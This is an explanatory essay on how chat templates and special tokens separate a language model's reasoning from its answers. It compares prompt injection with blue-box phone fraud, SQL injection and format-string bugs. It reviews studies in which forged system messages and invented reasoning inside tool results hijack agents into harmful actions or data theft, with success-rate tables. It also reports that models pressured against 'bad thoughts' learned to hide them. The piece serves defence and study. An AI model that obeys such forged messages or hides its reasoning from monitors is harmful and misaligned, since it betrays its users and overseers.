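# Keeping a language model's private reasoning separate from its public output

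## One stream of text for instructions, reasoning and answers

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out its working before it answered, and other companies followed. Such models are usually called reasoning models, and their working is called a chain of thought, or simply reasoning.

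A language model's reasoning and answer are parts of one long text, which also contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and anything the model has fetched from the web. Only labels written into that text separate the parts. The user normally sees the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, displayed separately. Because everything is in one text, the model may treat something an outsider wrote as its own reasoning, or as an order from someone it should obey. The reasoning may also be shown to people who were not supposed to read it.

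### Tokens, templates and roles

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number, its id. The tokenizer for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to run, has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Nearly all stand for ordinary text. A few are special tokens, whose ids are reserved for marking structure, such as the start of a message, and ordinary text should never produce them.

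An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies whose text it is: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. A fixed set of rules called the chat template turns this list into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens and role names in the right places. Most developers never see this sequence. When OpenAI gave programmers access to ChatGPT in 2023, it asked them for lists of messages, but the model still received a sequence of tokens, according to the announcement quoted in Keshwani's notes on chat formats.

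The format for gpt-oss is public and is called Harmony. OpenAI's guide, *OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (2025), illustrates it with a short conversation about the weather. The system and developer messages come first and contain the date, the instructions and a list of available tools. The user's message follows, made up of a start marker, the word "user", a marker that closes the header, the question "What is the weather in Tokyo?" and an end marker. The assistant's first message begins with a start marker, the word "assistant", a channel marker, the word "analysis" and the header-closing marker. Next comes the private reasoning, a note that the user wants the weather and that a tool can supply it, followed by an end marker. The assistant's second message is on a channel named "commentary", and its header addresses it to the weather function. It contains a small piece of structured data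 naming Tokyo and ends with a special token that signals a tool call. The tool's message then has the tool's name in place of the role and reports 20 degrees and sun.

OpenAI's example stops there, ready for the model to continue. The model would naturally write one more assistant message, on a channel named "final", telling the user that it is 20 degrees and sunny in Tokyo, and then a marker that ends the reply.

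In this example, the user wrote six words and the weather service supplied a temperature. The application's software put the markers around both. The model wrote everything else after the opening instructions, including the markers that switch from analysis to commentary to final. When the model produces the tool-call marker, the software stops it, runs the function, appends the result to the stream and starts the model again on the full text.

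The split between private and public text depends on a marker that the model itself has to write. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that a parser (a program that reads the output for its structure) watches for the analysis marker and routes the text after it into a separate stream. The reasoning between the markers is ordinary text. OpenAI's guide includes the raw token ids for a simple example in which the model works out 2 + 2. Of the 36 ids in the output, seven are special tokens, all numbered above 200,000. The other 29 are plain text, including the words "analysis", "assistant" and "final", which label the parts. The sum appears once in the reasoning and once in the answer, as the same four ids both times, so those ids alone don't show whether the text is private or public.

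Once the model has given its final answer, the software should delete the analysis messages before the next question, though it may keep the function calls. If the model has only made a tool call so far, the software has to keep those messages because the model still needs them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) sets out these rules, and whoever runs the model has to implement them.

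That is easy to get wrong. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face compared the template published there for gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's specification and posted a list of discrepancies, mostly in tool calls, under the title *Errors in chat template compared to spec*. In vllm-mlx, a program for running models, the *harmony render* component uses OpenAI's own library instead of the template, and its documentation describes the job as "delicate".

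As far as outsiders can tell, closed models follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page on reasoning in its Claude models, also uses a weather question as its example. It describes the reasoning, tool call, result and answer as a single assistant turn that pauses for the tool and resumes. Developers receive separate labelled blocks for thinking and text, and never handle the markers.

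### From typed labels to channels

The labels "User:" and "Assistant:" began as a trick for getting answers from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The model continued whatever text it received, and the most likely continuation of a question was sometimes another question. People found that if they wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, an answer became the likely continuation, because the training data contained a lot of dialogue. Both labels were ordinary text, so anyone could type them.

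In March 2023 OpenAI replaced them with Chat Markup Language, or ChatML (Rickard, 2023, *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*). Each message now had a header, which identified who wrote it, and contents, with special tokens at the start and end. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* adds that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these tokens, so they were part of what the model had learned.

OpenAI's own description of the format survives in a copy that edwardzjl (2023) posted in *openai's chat markup language*. It shows a conversation written either as a list in which the special tokens are separate objects from the text, or as a single string with the markers spelled out in characters. OpenAI labelled the string unsafe because a user who typed the characters of a marker could inject a message, "similar to SQL injections", a problem that database queries had decades earlier. OpenAI therefore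 knew about the weakness from the first version of the format.

The document also argued that ChatML gave an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", because it made the source of each piece of text explicit. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had so far trained its models on only a few system messages, and that the models gave much more weight to examples from the user. Even a correctly written system label had little influence, because the models had been given little training on it.

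Reasoning models also needed a boundary inside the assistant's message, between the reasoning and the answer. According to *ChatML vs Harmony*, a comparison of the two designs, formats in the ChatML family enclose the reasoning in a pair of tags and put the answer after the closing tag. Ronacher describes how DwarfStar, a program for running models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses such tags to turn reasoning on or off. The program starts the reply with the opening tag to make the model reason, or with the closing tag to make it continue as if the reasoning were already over.

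Harmony, released with gpt-oss in August 2025, gave every assistant message a named channel. OpenAI says the channel indicates who is meant to see the message.

| Channel | What the model writes there | Intended reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| analysis | Private reasoning; usually also calls to built-in tools such as the web browser | The software, and developers or researchers who monitor the model; not the user |
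| commentary | Calls to the developer's own functions; sometimes a short notice of what the model is about to do | The software for the calls, the user for the notices |
| final | The answer | The user |

The commentary channel, in the middle row, carries both function calls and notices that OpenAI meant users to read. A developer who shows users only the final channel will drop the notices, and one who also shows commentary has to separate them from the function calls.

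In its format guide, OpenAI warns that messages in the analysis channel do not meet the safety standard of final messages and that developers should avoid showing them to users. In the model card, it tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users. OpenAI also warns, in a separate guide to raw reasoning, that the text may reveal information the developer wanted to keep private, such as the rules in the model's instructions.

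### Why providers hide the reasoning

OpenAI can only give advice about gpt-oss, since anyone with the weights can read everything the model writes. With closed models, the company decides what users see. When OpenAI introduced the o1 models in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it announced that users would see a model-written summary instead of the reasoning itself. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring.

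User experience is the easiest reason to believe for separating reasoning from answers, because few people want to scroll through a long trace to find the answer. On problems from AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem to reach an answer that is a single number. Ronacher also finds the traces of open models long and often confusing.

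The announcement did not elaborate on competitive advantage. The obvious reading, which Willison gives in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, is that OpenAI did not want rivals training their own models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Willison was still unhappy with the decision to hide the reasoning, because a developer who runs a complicated prompt can no longer check how the model arrived at its result. OpenAI conceded that this had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer.

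OpenAI wants to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehavior, such as manipulating the user. This works only if the reasoning is legible and faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reaches its output. Training the model to keep its reasoning polite and within policy would put that at risk. The gpt-oss model card cites OpenAI's finding that models under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore does not train the reasoning this way, so it may contain things the company would never allow in an answer and does not want users to see.

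Only the last step calls for secrecy, and a company doesn't have to take it. OpenAI also put no direct pressure on the reasoning when it trained gpt-oss, but it released those models with their reasoning visible to everyone who runs them and left the filtering to developers. A company that cared only about monitoring could do the same with its closed models. The wish not to be copied probably explains much of why companies hide the reasoning of closed models instead.

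Anthropic's current practice is at least as strict. None of its settings returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent models the reasoning field is empty by default. The documentation gives "preventing misuse" as the purpose of summarising, a broad phrase that could cover copying among other things. Leaving the field empty also lets the answer start arriving sooner, according to the documentation.

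### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers would describe the two possible failures as a loss of integrity and a loss of confidentiality. Integrity here means that nobody else can write text that passes as the model's reasoning or as the words of a trusted role. Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised can read the reasoning. For a closed model, nearly everyone outside the provider is unauthorised. For gpt-oss, the developer may read all of the reasoning, but the developer's users should not.

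Keeping a model's reasoning secret and preventing others from forging it are separate problems. Anyone can download gpt-oss and read its reasoning, but a company that builds a product on it still needs to be sure that a web page cannot insert forged reasoning into the model's stream of text. An attacker who never sees a model's real reasoning may still be able to imitate it passably.

Role labels give only partial integrity, because the model has to learn to respect them. Text from outside can pass as the model's own reasoning even without counterfeit markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) placed invented reasoning in user prompts and tool outputs, which were correctly labeled as coming from outside. Their attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with a baseline near zero, because the models responded to the style of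 the text rather than its label. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow role labels, using many examples of conflicts between roles to teach it to rank system above developer and developer above user. But the two gpt-oss models generally did worse than the company's closed o4-mini on tests of that ranking, and the model card says more research is needed to understand why.

In communications engineering, a control signal is in-band if it travels over the same path as the content it controls, and out-of-band if it travels over a path the content cannot reach. Telephone networks once used in-band signalling, sending switching commands as tones on the line that carried the callers' voices. Role labels and channel markers are also in-band, but their special tokens have their own ids. If the tokenizer never produces those ids from typed text, outsiders cannot write the markers, though this does not restrict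 the words between them.

Confidentiality also depends on how the text gets from the model to the user. The parser that withholds the reasoning finds it by markers in the output, so it can withhold only what the model has correctly marked as reasoning. Some providers also send the reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form and expect it back with the next request, so the encryption has to keep it secret on machines the provider does not control.

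## In-band control signals before language models

People were forging in-band control signals decades before anyone wrote a chat template. The best-known case is the American long-distance telephone network, where a caller could whistle a note that the switching equipment accepted as a control signal. Database queries and the text-formatting functions of the C programming language had much the same weakness. Engineers found an effective fix in each case, usually after years of partial fixes, and people now propose many of the same ideas for language models.

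### The 2600 Hz tone

In the 1950s the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, was replacing long-distance operators with automatic switches. Each trunk, or line between exchanges, carried one call at a time, and the equipment at both ends had to detect whether it was free. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) described the method. While a trunk was idle, each end sent a steady tone down it. The calling end stopped its tone when a call began and restarted it when the caller hung up, and the far end then released the line. On the newer equipment the tone was at 2600 Hz, a high note but still within the range that a telephone carries.

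Putting the 2,600 Hz tone in the voice range saved money because the network could carry it along with the voice. According to the talk *the dangers of in-band signalling*, the long-distance network carried sound between 300 and 3,000 Hz and was liable to remove or distort anything else. Some equipment used a tone outside that range, at 3,700 Hz, but then every point where circuits met needed extra machinery to detect the tone, convert it and put it back.

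The designers knew that voices could imitate the signal, and they measured how often this happened. They connected test receivers in New York to trunks running to Boston, Toronto, Miami and other cities, and counted false signals over about 20,000 calls for most of the frequencies they tried. False signals became much rarer as the frequency went up, so they chose a high frequency. In one set of observations at 2600 Hz, they found 69 false signals. Speech caused 48 of them, the circuits caused ten, and an adult whistling caused two. The usual speech sound to cause false signals at that frequency was the long "e" in words like "feet".

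The main defence against mistaking speech for a signal was called guard action. The receiver treated sound at other frequencies as evidence against a signal, so ordinary speech, which mixes many frequencies, usually didn't register as one. Making the guard too sensitive would have let line noise block genuine signals. Guard action also protected only against accidental imitation, since a clean whistle at the right pitch has hardly any sound at other frequencies.

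When a caller sent the tone on purpose, the far end of the trunk treated the call as over and waited for a new one. The exchange at the near end had received no such signal, so it kept the caller connected, and its billing records still showed the original call, often to a free number. *The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990) describes how people exploited this with "blue boxes", small devices that produced the network's tones.

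Bell could hardly keep the tones secret, because it had publicised them. *Phreaking Politics in Modern America* (Bruggeman, 2026) lists an advertisement in Popular Mechanics that compared dialling to playing a tune, a film with the actual tones on its soundtrack, and a nearly step-by-step guide in the company's own technical journal. According to Washington State Magazine, an 18-year-old engineering student used a 1960 paper on signalling to work out how to make free calls. By 1971 newspaper readers could learn about the flaw from Orth's *For Whom Ma Bell Tolls Not*, which explained that the control tones used the same circuit as speech.

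AT&T sometimes changed the tones or made them more complicated, as the security writer Bruce Schneier recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). It also pursued callers who committed electronic fraud. In *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article from about 1978 in a Bell System magazine, Gum and Oxford reported 160 arrests and 144 convictions in 1976. They put provable losses from this fraud at a million dollars a year and thought the real total might be many times higher.

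Catching blue box users was slow. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony from a Nevada telephone company that looked for implausible calls, such as a half-hour call to an airline's information office. The company gave the FBI about 32 numbers over six months in 1973, and five cases led to indictments. The FBI agent in charge thought the same approach would be almost impossible in a big-city apartment building.

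A separate data link between exchanges ended the problem. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) describes the system, which linked exchanges in Madison and Chicago in May 1976. It carried the signals for many trunks on a path that customers couldn't reach. Ritchie and Menard mention fraud in only half a sentence when listing reasons for the change. They wrote more about speed, since a call over several trunks could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, and they also mentioned the expense of tone equipment at both ends of every voice channel.

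In a companion paper, Dahlbom and Ryan trace the idea to a 1922 trial in which telegraph circuits carried the signals for trunks between New York and Philadelphia. Flory notes that the industry had considered the method in the 1950s and rejected it as too costly and difficult. The flaw probably lasted so long because fixing it meant replacing the switches, and it began to go away once AT&T was replacing them for other reasons.

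A later version of the separate link, Signalling System 7 (SS7), became standard in the 1980s. The link ran between exchanges, so it did not stop people from faking the tones that pay phones sent to report dropped coins. Schneier's claim that whistling into a phone no longer mattered after SS7 is therefore slightly oversimplified.

SS7's separate path kept ordinary callers away from the controls, but SS7 had no way to check who had really sent a command, so anyone who got onto the path could send one. Its designers assumed that only a limited number of telephone companies, which trusted one another, would ever connect to it. By the 2010s many more companies had access, and some resold it. In 2014 the German researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl showed that anyone with access could track phones and intercept calls. In 2017 the operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that criminals had used SS7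 to divert text messages containing banking codes and take money from customers' accounts in Germany.

### SQL injection

Most websites keep their data in a database and send it queries in a language called SQL. The control signals here are SQL's keywords and punctuation, especially the quotation marks that show where a piece of text begins and ends. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's national computer emergency response team, uses the example of looking up a restaurant's street. A program can build that query by joining strings, or it can put a placeholder in the query and supply the name separately, as a bound parameter:

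```
# Joined strings
run("SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Bound parameter
run("SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = ?", name)
```

For a restaurant called Zur Post, both versions give the same result. For Fred's Pizza, the apostrophe ends the name early in the first version's query, so the database reads the rest of the name as SQL and reports an error. If someone instead enters valid SQL after the apostrophe, the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, and it can let an outsider read or change a whole database through an ordinary web form.

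In the second version, the database fixes the structure of the query before it deals with the name. The query will find the rows where the name equals a particular value and return the street, and the name only supplies that value. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can receive the value in a separate message along with its length in bytes, so it doesn't need to look for a closing quotation mark. It treats the apostrophe in Fred's Pizza, and anything an attacker puts after it, as characters to compare.

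Bound parameters can stand only for values. If users can choose which column to sort by, the program still has to write a column name into the query, so programmers usually have it accept only names from a short list.

In an older fix, called escaping, the program marks each apostrophe in the user's text so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. This works if programmers do it correctly every time. Many companies also put a filter in front of the website to block input that looks like an attack. CERT.at calls such filters a band-aid or second line of defence, and prefers bound parameters, which it calls prepared statements.

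Hackers described SQL injection in the 1990s. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the attacks peaked around 2010. He says better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and that websites now rarely have the flaw. He may be understating how common it still is. In 2023 a criminal group used SQL injection against MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. The remedy works, but only in programs whose developers use it.

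### Format strings

The C function printf prints text according to a template, called a format string, in which codes beginning with a percent sign mark where to insert values. To print a user's name, a programmer can write `printf("%s", name)`. The shorter `printf(name)` usually prints the same thing, so the mistake is easy to miss, but it uses the user's text as the template. If that text contains codes, printf prints whatever is in memory where the missing values should be. One of the codes writes to memory. In 2000 attackers used a flaw of this kind to take over servers running WU-FTPD, a popular file-transfer program.

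Programmers can escape text here too, by doubling every percent sign. This fails when text passes through two formatting functions, because the first turns each doubled sign back into a single one, which the second treats as a code. The lasting fix was to write the format into the program as a constant and pass the user's text only as a value. Compilers can check that programs follow this rule.

The Java logging library Log4j undid that kind of separation through a flaw known as Log4Shell, disclosed in late 2021. Many programmers had correctly passed user text to Log4j as a separate value, but Log4j assembled the message and then searched the finished text for further codes. One of those codes could make it fetch and run a program from another computer. A chat template does something similar when it joins separate messages into one stream.

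### Four remedies

The table lists the remedies from these cases, together with the authentication that SS7 lacked.

| Remedy | Example | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escaping | Marking apostrophes in SQL; doubling percent signs in a format string | Someone escapes every piece of outside text, the right number of times, for the program that will read it |
| Typed or length-marked fields | Bound parameters; constant formats | No later step joins the fields and parses the result |
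| A separate path | The data link between telephone exchanges | Outsiders cannot get onto the path |
| Authentication bound to context | A signed payment order with a serial number | The key stays secret, and the receiver checks both the signature and the context |

Typed and length-marked fields are closely related. The receiving program uses a field's type to determine what kind of thing to expect, such as a value rather than a command. It uses the length to find where the field ends, so nothing inside the field can end it early. Database systems often use both.

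To authenticate a message, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from it and attaches the code. A receiver who checks the code and finds it correct knows that someone with the key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. The code alone doesn't show whether the message is a repeat or was meant for a different context. If a bank accepts an authenticated order to pay £100, a thief who copies the order can submit it again, and the code will still be correct. The usual solution is to include context in the calculation, such as a serial number, the recipient and the session, and to have the receiver reject any message that doesn't match or that it has already accepted. The same problem arises when a provider gives encrypted reasoning to a customer's software and later accepts it back.

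### A grammar and a learned habit

Schneier used the telephone story to argue that language models cannot be fixed the way the phone network was. He traced prompt injection to the same mixing of data and commands. Companies can block individual attacks once they know about them, but the variations are endless. AT&T could move its commands to another path because callers' voices were never supposed to control a switch. Schneier argued that a language model's data is supposed to affect what the system does, and that this is a large part of what makes it useful. He expected defences to stay piecemeal, as AT&T's had been before that change, although he thought a researcher might one day find a way to separate data from commands.

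A model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, so his claim that language models "self-modify" based on their input is loosely worded, but his argument doesn't depend on it. An assistant that summarises an email has to let the email determine the summary. If a user asks it to carry out the to-do list in an attached file, it should follow the list, even though the file is data. Whether a sentence in a document should influence the model depends on what the user wanted, which a rule about quotation marks can't determine.

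The NCSC has become more pessimistic about comparing prompt injection with SQL injection in databases. Around 2023 it suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now calls the comparison dangerous because it encourages web developers to expect a fix as complete as bound parameters. He gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter has asked a model to score. A database handles instructions differently from data, but a language model, he writes, has only the "next token".

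He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he doubts they can fix this one. He advises making attacks less likely and limiting the damage they can do, and perhaps avoiding language models altogether where the remaining risk is too high.

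The "next token" argument is weaker than it seems, because a model that predicts tokens could still receive reliable information about where each token came from if its designers supplied it by a route that outside text couldn't reach. It is harder to know how the model would use that information. A database has a finite set of rules for what counts as code. Programmers can inspect those rules, and an apostrophe in a bound parameter is treated as data every time. A model has only learned from examples how much to rely on a label, and nobody can yet tell from its weights how it will treat wording it has never seen. In tests by Ye and colleagues, invented reasoning often fooled frontier models even though its labels were correct.

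The comparison works much better for the software around the model. The tokenizer, the chat template and the parser that reads the output are ordinary programs with fixed rules. Those rules determine whether text typed by a user can become a special token, so the old remedies should work there about as well as they do in a database. CERT.at had seen no equivalent of a prepared statement for language models. That seems right for the whole system, but a tokenizer that never produces special tokens from user text provides at least part of the same protection.

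Filters work less well for language models than for SQL. SQL has a limited vocabulary and a strict syntax, so a filter has some chance of recognising it. Almost any English sentence could be an instruction to a language model, as CERT.at points out, and a filter able to judge such sentences would probably have to be another language model, which an attacker could also try to mislead.

In some ways a human assistant is a closer comparison than a database. CERT.at recalls a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with a vague "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check the email, but the secretary followed its instructions. A commenter on Schneier's essay noted that people can be tricked too, and we still trust our assistants. Schneier replied that it matters how often people and AI systems make mistakes and whether they make the same kinds, and that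 we have had millennia to learn about human mistakes. An office can limit what a secretary may approve alone. David C recommends similar limits for models, with ordinary software restricting what the system can do, whatever the model has read.

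## How typed text can become a control token

Most tokenizers for chat models first search for strings that spell special tokens and replace each one with its reserved id. They then split the remaining text into ordinary tokens, typically by starting from single bytes and joining neighbours according to a fixed list of merges. Developers compile that list from a large sample of text, so common words usually become one token and unusual strings become several.

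The characters of a marker can therefore become either one special token or several ordinary ones. In Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, the marker that starts a message has twelve characters. The model receives them as a single special token if the tokenizer runs the search step, and as six ordinary tokens otherwise. Both sequences decode to the same text, so the request and the logs look identical in either case. The tokenizer runs on the server and its settings determine which sequence the model receives, so the person who typed the characters can't control it.

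Ideally, a program would search for markers only in the text that the chat template adds, not in anything a user or a website wrote. Many programs can't do this because the template first joins everything into one string. According to the documentation of llama.cpp, a program for running open models, nothing then distinguishes the template's markers from typed ones. The template engine in llama.cpp avoids this problem by tracking which characters came from outside the template.

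Some popular software converts markers typed as ordinary text into special tokens. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested six markers on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The model received the special token whether they put the marker in a user's message or in a tool result.

### Warnings and crashes

OpenAI compared typed markers to SQL injection when it introduced ChatML in 2023. That August, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2023) described a related GPT-4 bug in *Little Bobby endoftext*. He had asked about a tokenizer, and GPT-4 suddenly began writing about obesity. It had produced the special token that marks the end of a document, then carried on as if an unrelated document had started. Carlini guessed that OpenAI's software stopped only at the token that ends a chat message, not at this older one. He reported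 the bug to OpenAI, which wasn't worried about anyone exploiting it. Safer handling of typed text would not have prevented the bug, because the model wrote the token itself.

A year later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave programmers a blunter warning, which Willison (2024) shared as *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. Karpathy blamed tokenizers that look for special tokens in any string they receive. He wrote that this led to bugs at best and, at worst, to vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". He wanted libraries to remove the feature, so that only separate code could add special tokens, and guessed that around half of existing code had bugs of this kind.

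That was a guess, but the defaults made it plausible. Hugging Face's library, which many developers use to load tokenizers, had added an option to split special tokens in August 2023, but its documentation page, *Tokenizer*, still lists the option as off by default. Willison thought the library's function for applying chat templates should handle the problem, though he wanted confirmation. The vLLM result suggests that programmers shouldn't rely on that function.

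Typed markers can also crash the software that runs a model. *Token Injection*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the security conference Black Hat Europe 2025, showed that a short text message could stop a server that many customers might be sharing. Models that accept pictures use special tokens as placeholders for the image data. If someone types a placeholder without attaching a picture, some programs look for data that isn't there and fail. The conference abstract lists six affected serving programs, including vLLM and Ollama, along with hosting services from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

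According to the slides, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA fixed the problem. Meta considered it something users could do only to themselves, and several open-source projects had not responded. Ding and colleagues also listed vLLM as fixed, but a public vulnerability record, CVE's *vLLM* (2026), describes a crash of this kind in every version from 0.6.1 until the release of 0.20.0. The record rates the flaw as medium severity because it can interrupt a service but doesn't reveal or alter data. Ding and colleagues also used an automated tool to look for ways to read or change other users' conversations, and found none. They could not see the systems' internals, so they recommended a deeper search.

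### Identical text, different ids

An attacker can crash a server just by confusing ordinary software. It is less clear how much a special token helps an attacker who wants the model to obey a forged message. The model might respond to how the marker looks, and if so, splitting it into ordinary tokens would do little to prevent the attack.

Zhan and colleagues tested this on InjecAgent, a set of cases in which a model working on a user's task reads a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. The attacker requests a harmful action in the "direct harm" cases and the user's private data in the "data stealing" cases. An attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the tool the attacker named. The attacker controls only the text of that one tool result.

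They placed each instruction inside a forged system message, complete with markers, and prepared prompts that were identical byte for byte. In one version the markers became special tokens, and in another they became ordinary ones. Splitting the markers also made the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, depending on the model, and the extra tokens might have changed the model's behaviour on their own. A third version therefore kept the special tokens but broke up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the number of tokens matched. The main measure, the identity gap, compares the two versions of equal length:

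identity gap = attack success rate with special ids kept − attack success rate with markers split

The researchers also tried the same instruction with plain-text labels such as "System:" instead of template markers. The table gives average attack success rates over three to five runs of 400 cases. The models are Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Because of rounding, some gaps are off by a tenth from the difference between the listed rates.

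| Model | Attack | Special ids kept, length matched | Markers split | Plain labels | Identity gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
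| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, the special token raised the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. The extra length made almost no difference, since the length-matched version stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack throughout. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, an attacker who couldn't get the special tokens through would have done better with plain labels than with a forged message containing split markers.

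Qwen3-8B behaved differently. Splitting the markers lowered attack success by only 8 points on direct harm and hardly at all on data stealing. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered it by 39 points, whereas the same change moved it by less than 10 points in either direction on the other models.

This is probably because Qwen3-8B inferred from the text that a new message was supposed to have started. The model writes out private reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned that reasoning off, the success rate of split-marker attacks on direct harm fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while attacks with special tokens became slightly more successful, so the gap between them widened from 8 points to 50. The gap also grew for Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, but only from about 18 points to 35.

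Here, reasoning seems to have helped the model follow the attack rather than notice it, by letting the model recognise the forged text as a message when it would otherwise have missed it. With the special token present, the model didn't need to reason about the message to act on it.

Qwen3-8B's 8-point gap changed with the forged message. It was roughly zero with a second message and 19 points with a third, while Llama-3.1's gap stayed between 54 and 62 points. The large gaps persisted when the researchers moved the extra tokens next to the markers, and when they ran two of the models with large gaps in different serving software.

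The gaps were smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models complete longer tasks and an attack counts only if it achieves the attacker's goal. Across 409 combinations of user task and attack, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. Attacks succeeded less often in AgentDojo to begin with, so splitting the markers could prevent fewer of them. For Llama-3.1 on the banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced attack success from 22.5% to 6.7%.

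### The marker's learned vector

A model uses each token id to look up a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training, and the rest of the network takes these vectors as input, not the ids. A special token has a single vector, while a marker split into several ordinary tokens has a vector for each of them. To test whether the vectors caused the effect, Zhan and colleagues left every token in place and swapped only the vectors at the marker positions.

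On Llama-3.1, the original attack succeeded in 98.2% of direct-harm cases. It still succeeded in 96.1% when the researchers substituted the vector of a different special token. Substituting the average of the vectors from the split marker lowered success to 58.4%, but the vector of the most similar ordinary token gave 98.4%. So the model's response depended on the vector, which didn't have to belong to a special token. On Qwen3-8B, another special token's vector also kept the attack at full strength, while the ordinary substitutes worked about as poorly as splitting the marker. The results on that model differed by only about 6 points, so the swaps are less informative there.

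The preference for special tokens seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. Untuned models don't end their turns properly, so counting successful attacks wasn't practical. The researchers used logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, to measure how strongly the model favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. They then calculated how much the special tokens added to the preference for the attacker's tool.

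| Model | Added by special tokens before tuning (logits) | After tuning (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

None of the three models clearly favoured special tokens before tuning, and two disfavoured them. All three favoured them after tuning, though by very different amounts. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this is because a model sees these tokens during tuning only where a message really begins or ends, so it learns to treat them as reliable evidence of a new message, possibly one with instructions to follow. The model treats a forged marker the same way if the tokenizer turns it into the special token. Three models is a small sample, but the explanation fits the vector swaps, and it is hard to see how a developer could teach a model to rely on its markers without this side effect.

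### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, that splitting markers made little difference. When they divided the markers in successful attacks on Qwen3-8B into single characters, the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets from the markers lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depended on text that looked like tags, not on particular special tokens.

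Zhan and colleagues think the measurement had hit its ceiling. They selected cases in a similar way, measured the probability of the attacker's tool, and also found almost no change on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1, the same probability fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. When they let Qwen3-8B write its full output and counted successful attacks, splitting the markers into characters lowered the success rate by 54 percentage points. A probability that starts above 99% in every selected case does not reliably indicate how often the attack works over a complete response.

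This is probably right, although the reproduction isn't exact. Deng and colleagues describe their figure as the probability of a token that begins a tool call, whereas Zhan and colleagues began the call for the model and measured which tool it would name. The forged text also differed, because Deng and colleagues used templates from an automated search for effective attacks. In one of Zhan and colleagues' own tests on Qwen3-8B, a different forged message succeeded about 94% of the time with or without special tokens, so the special token might add little to a strong enough forgery on that model.

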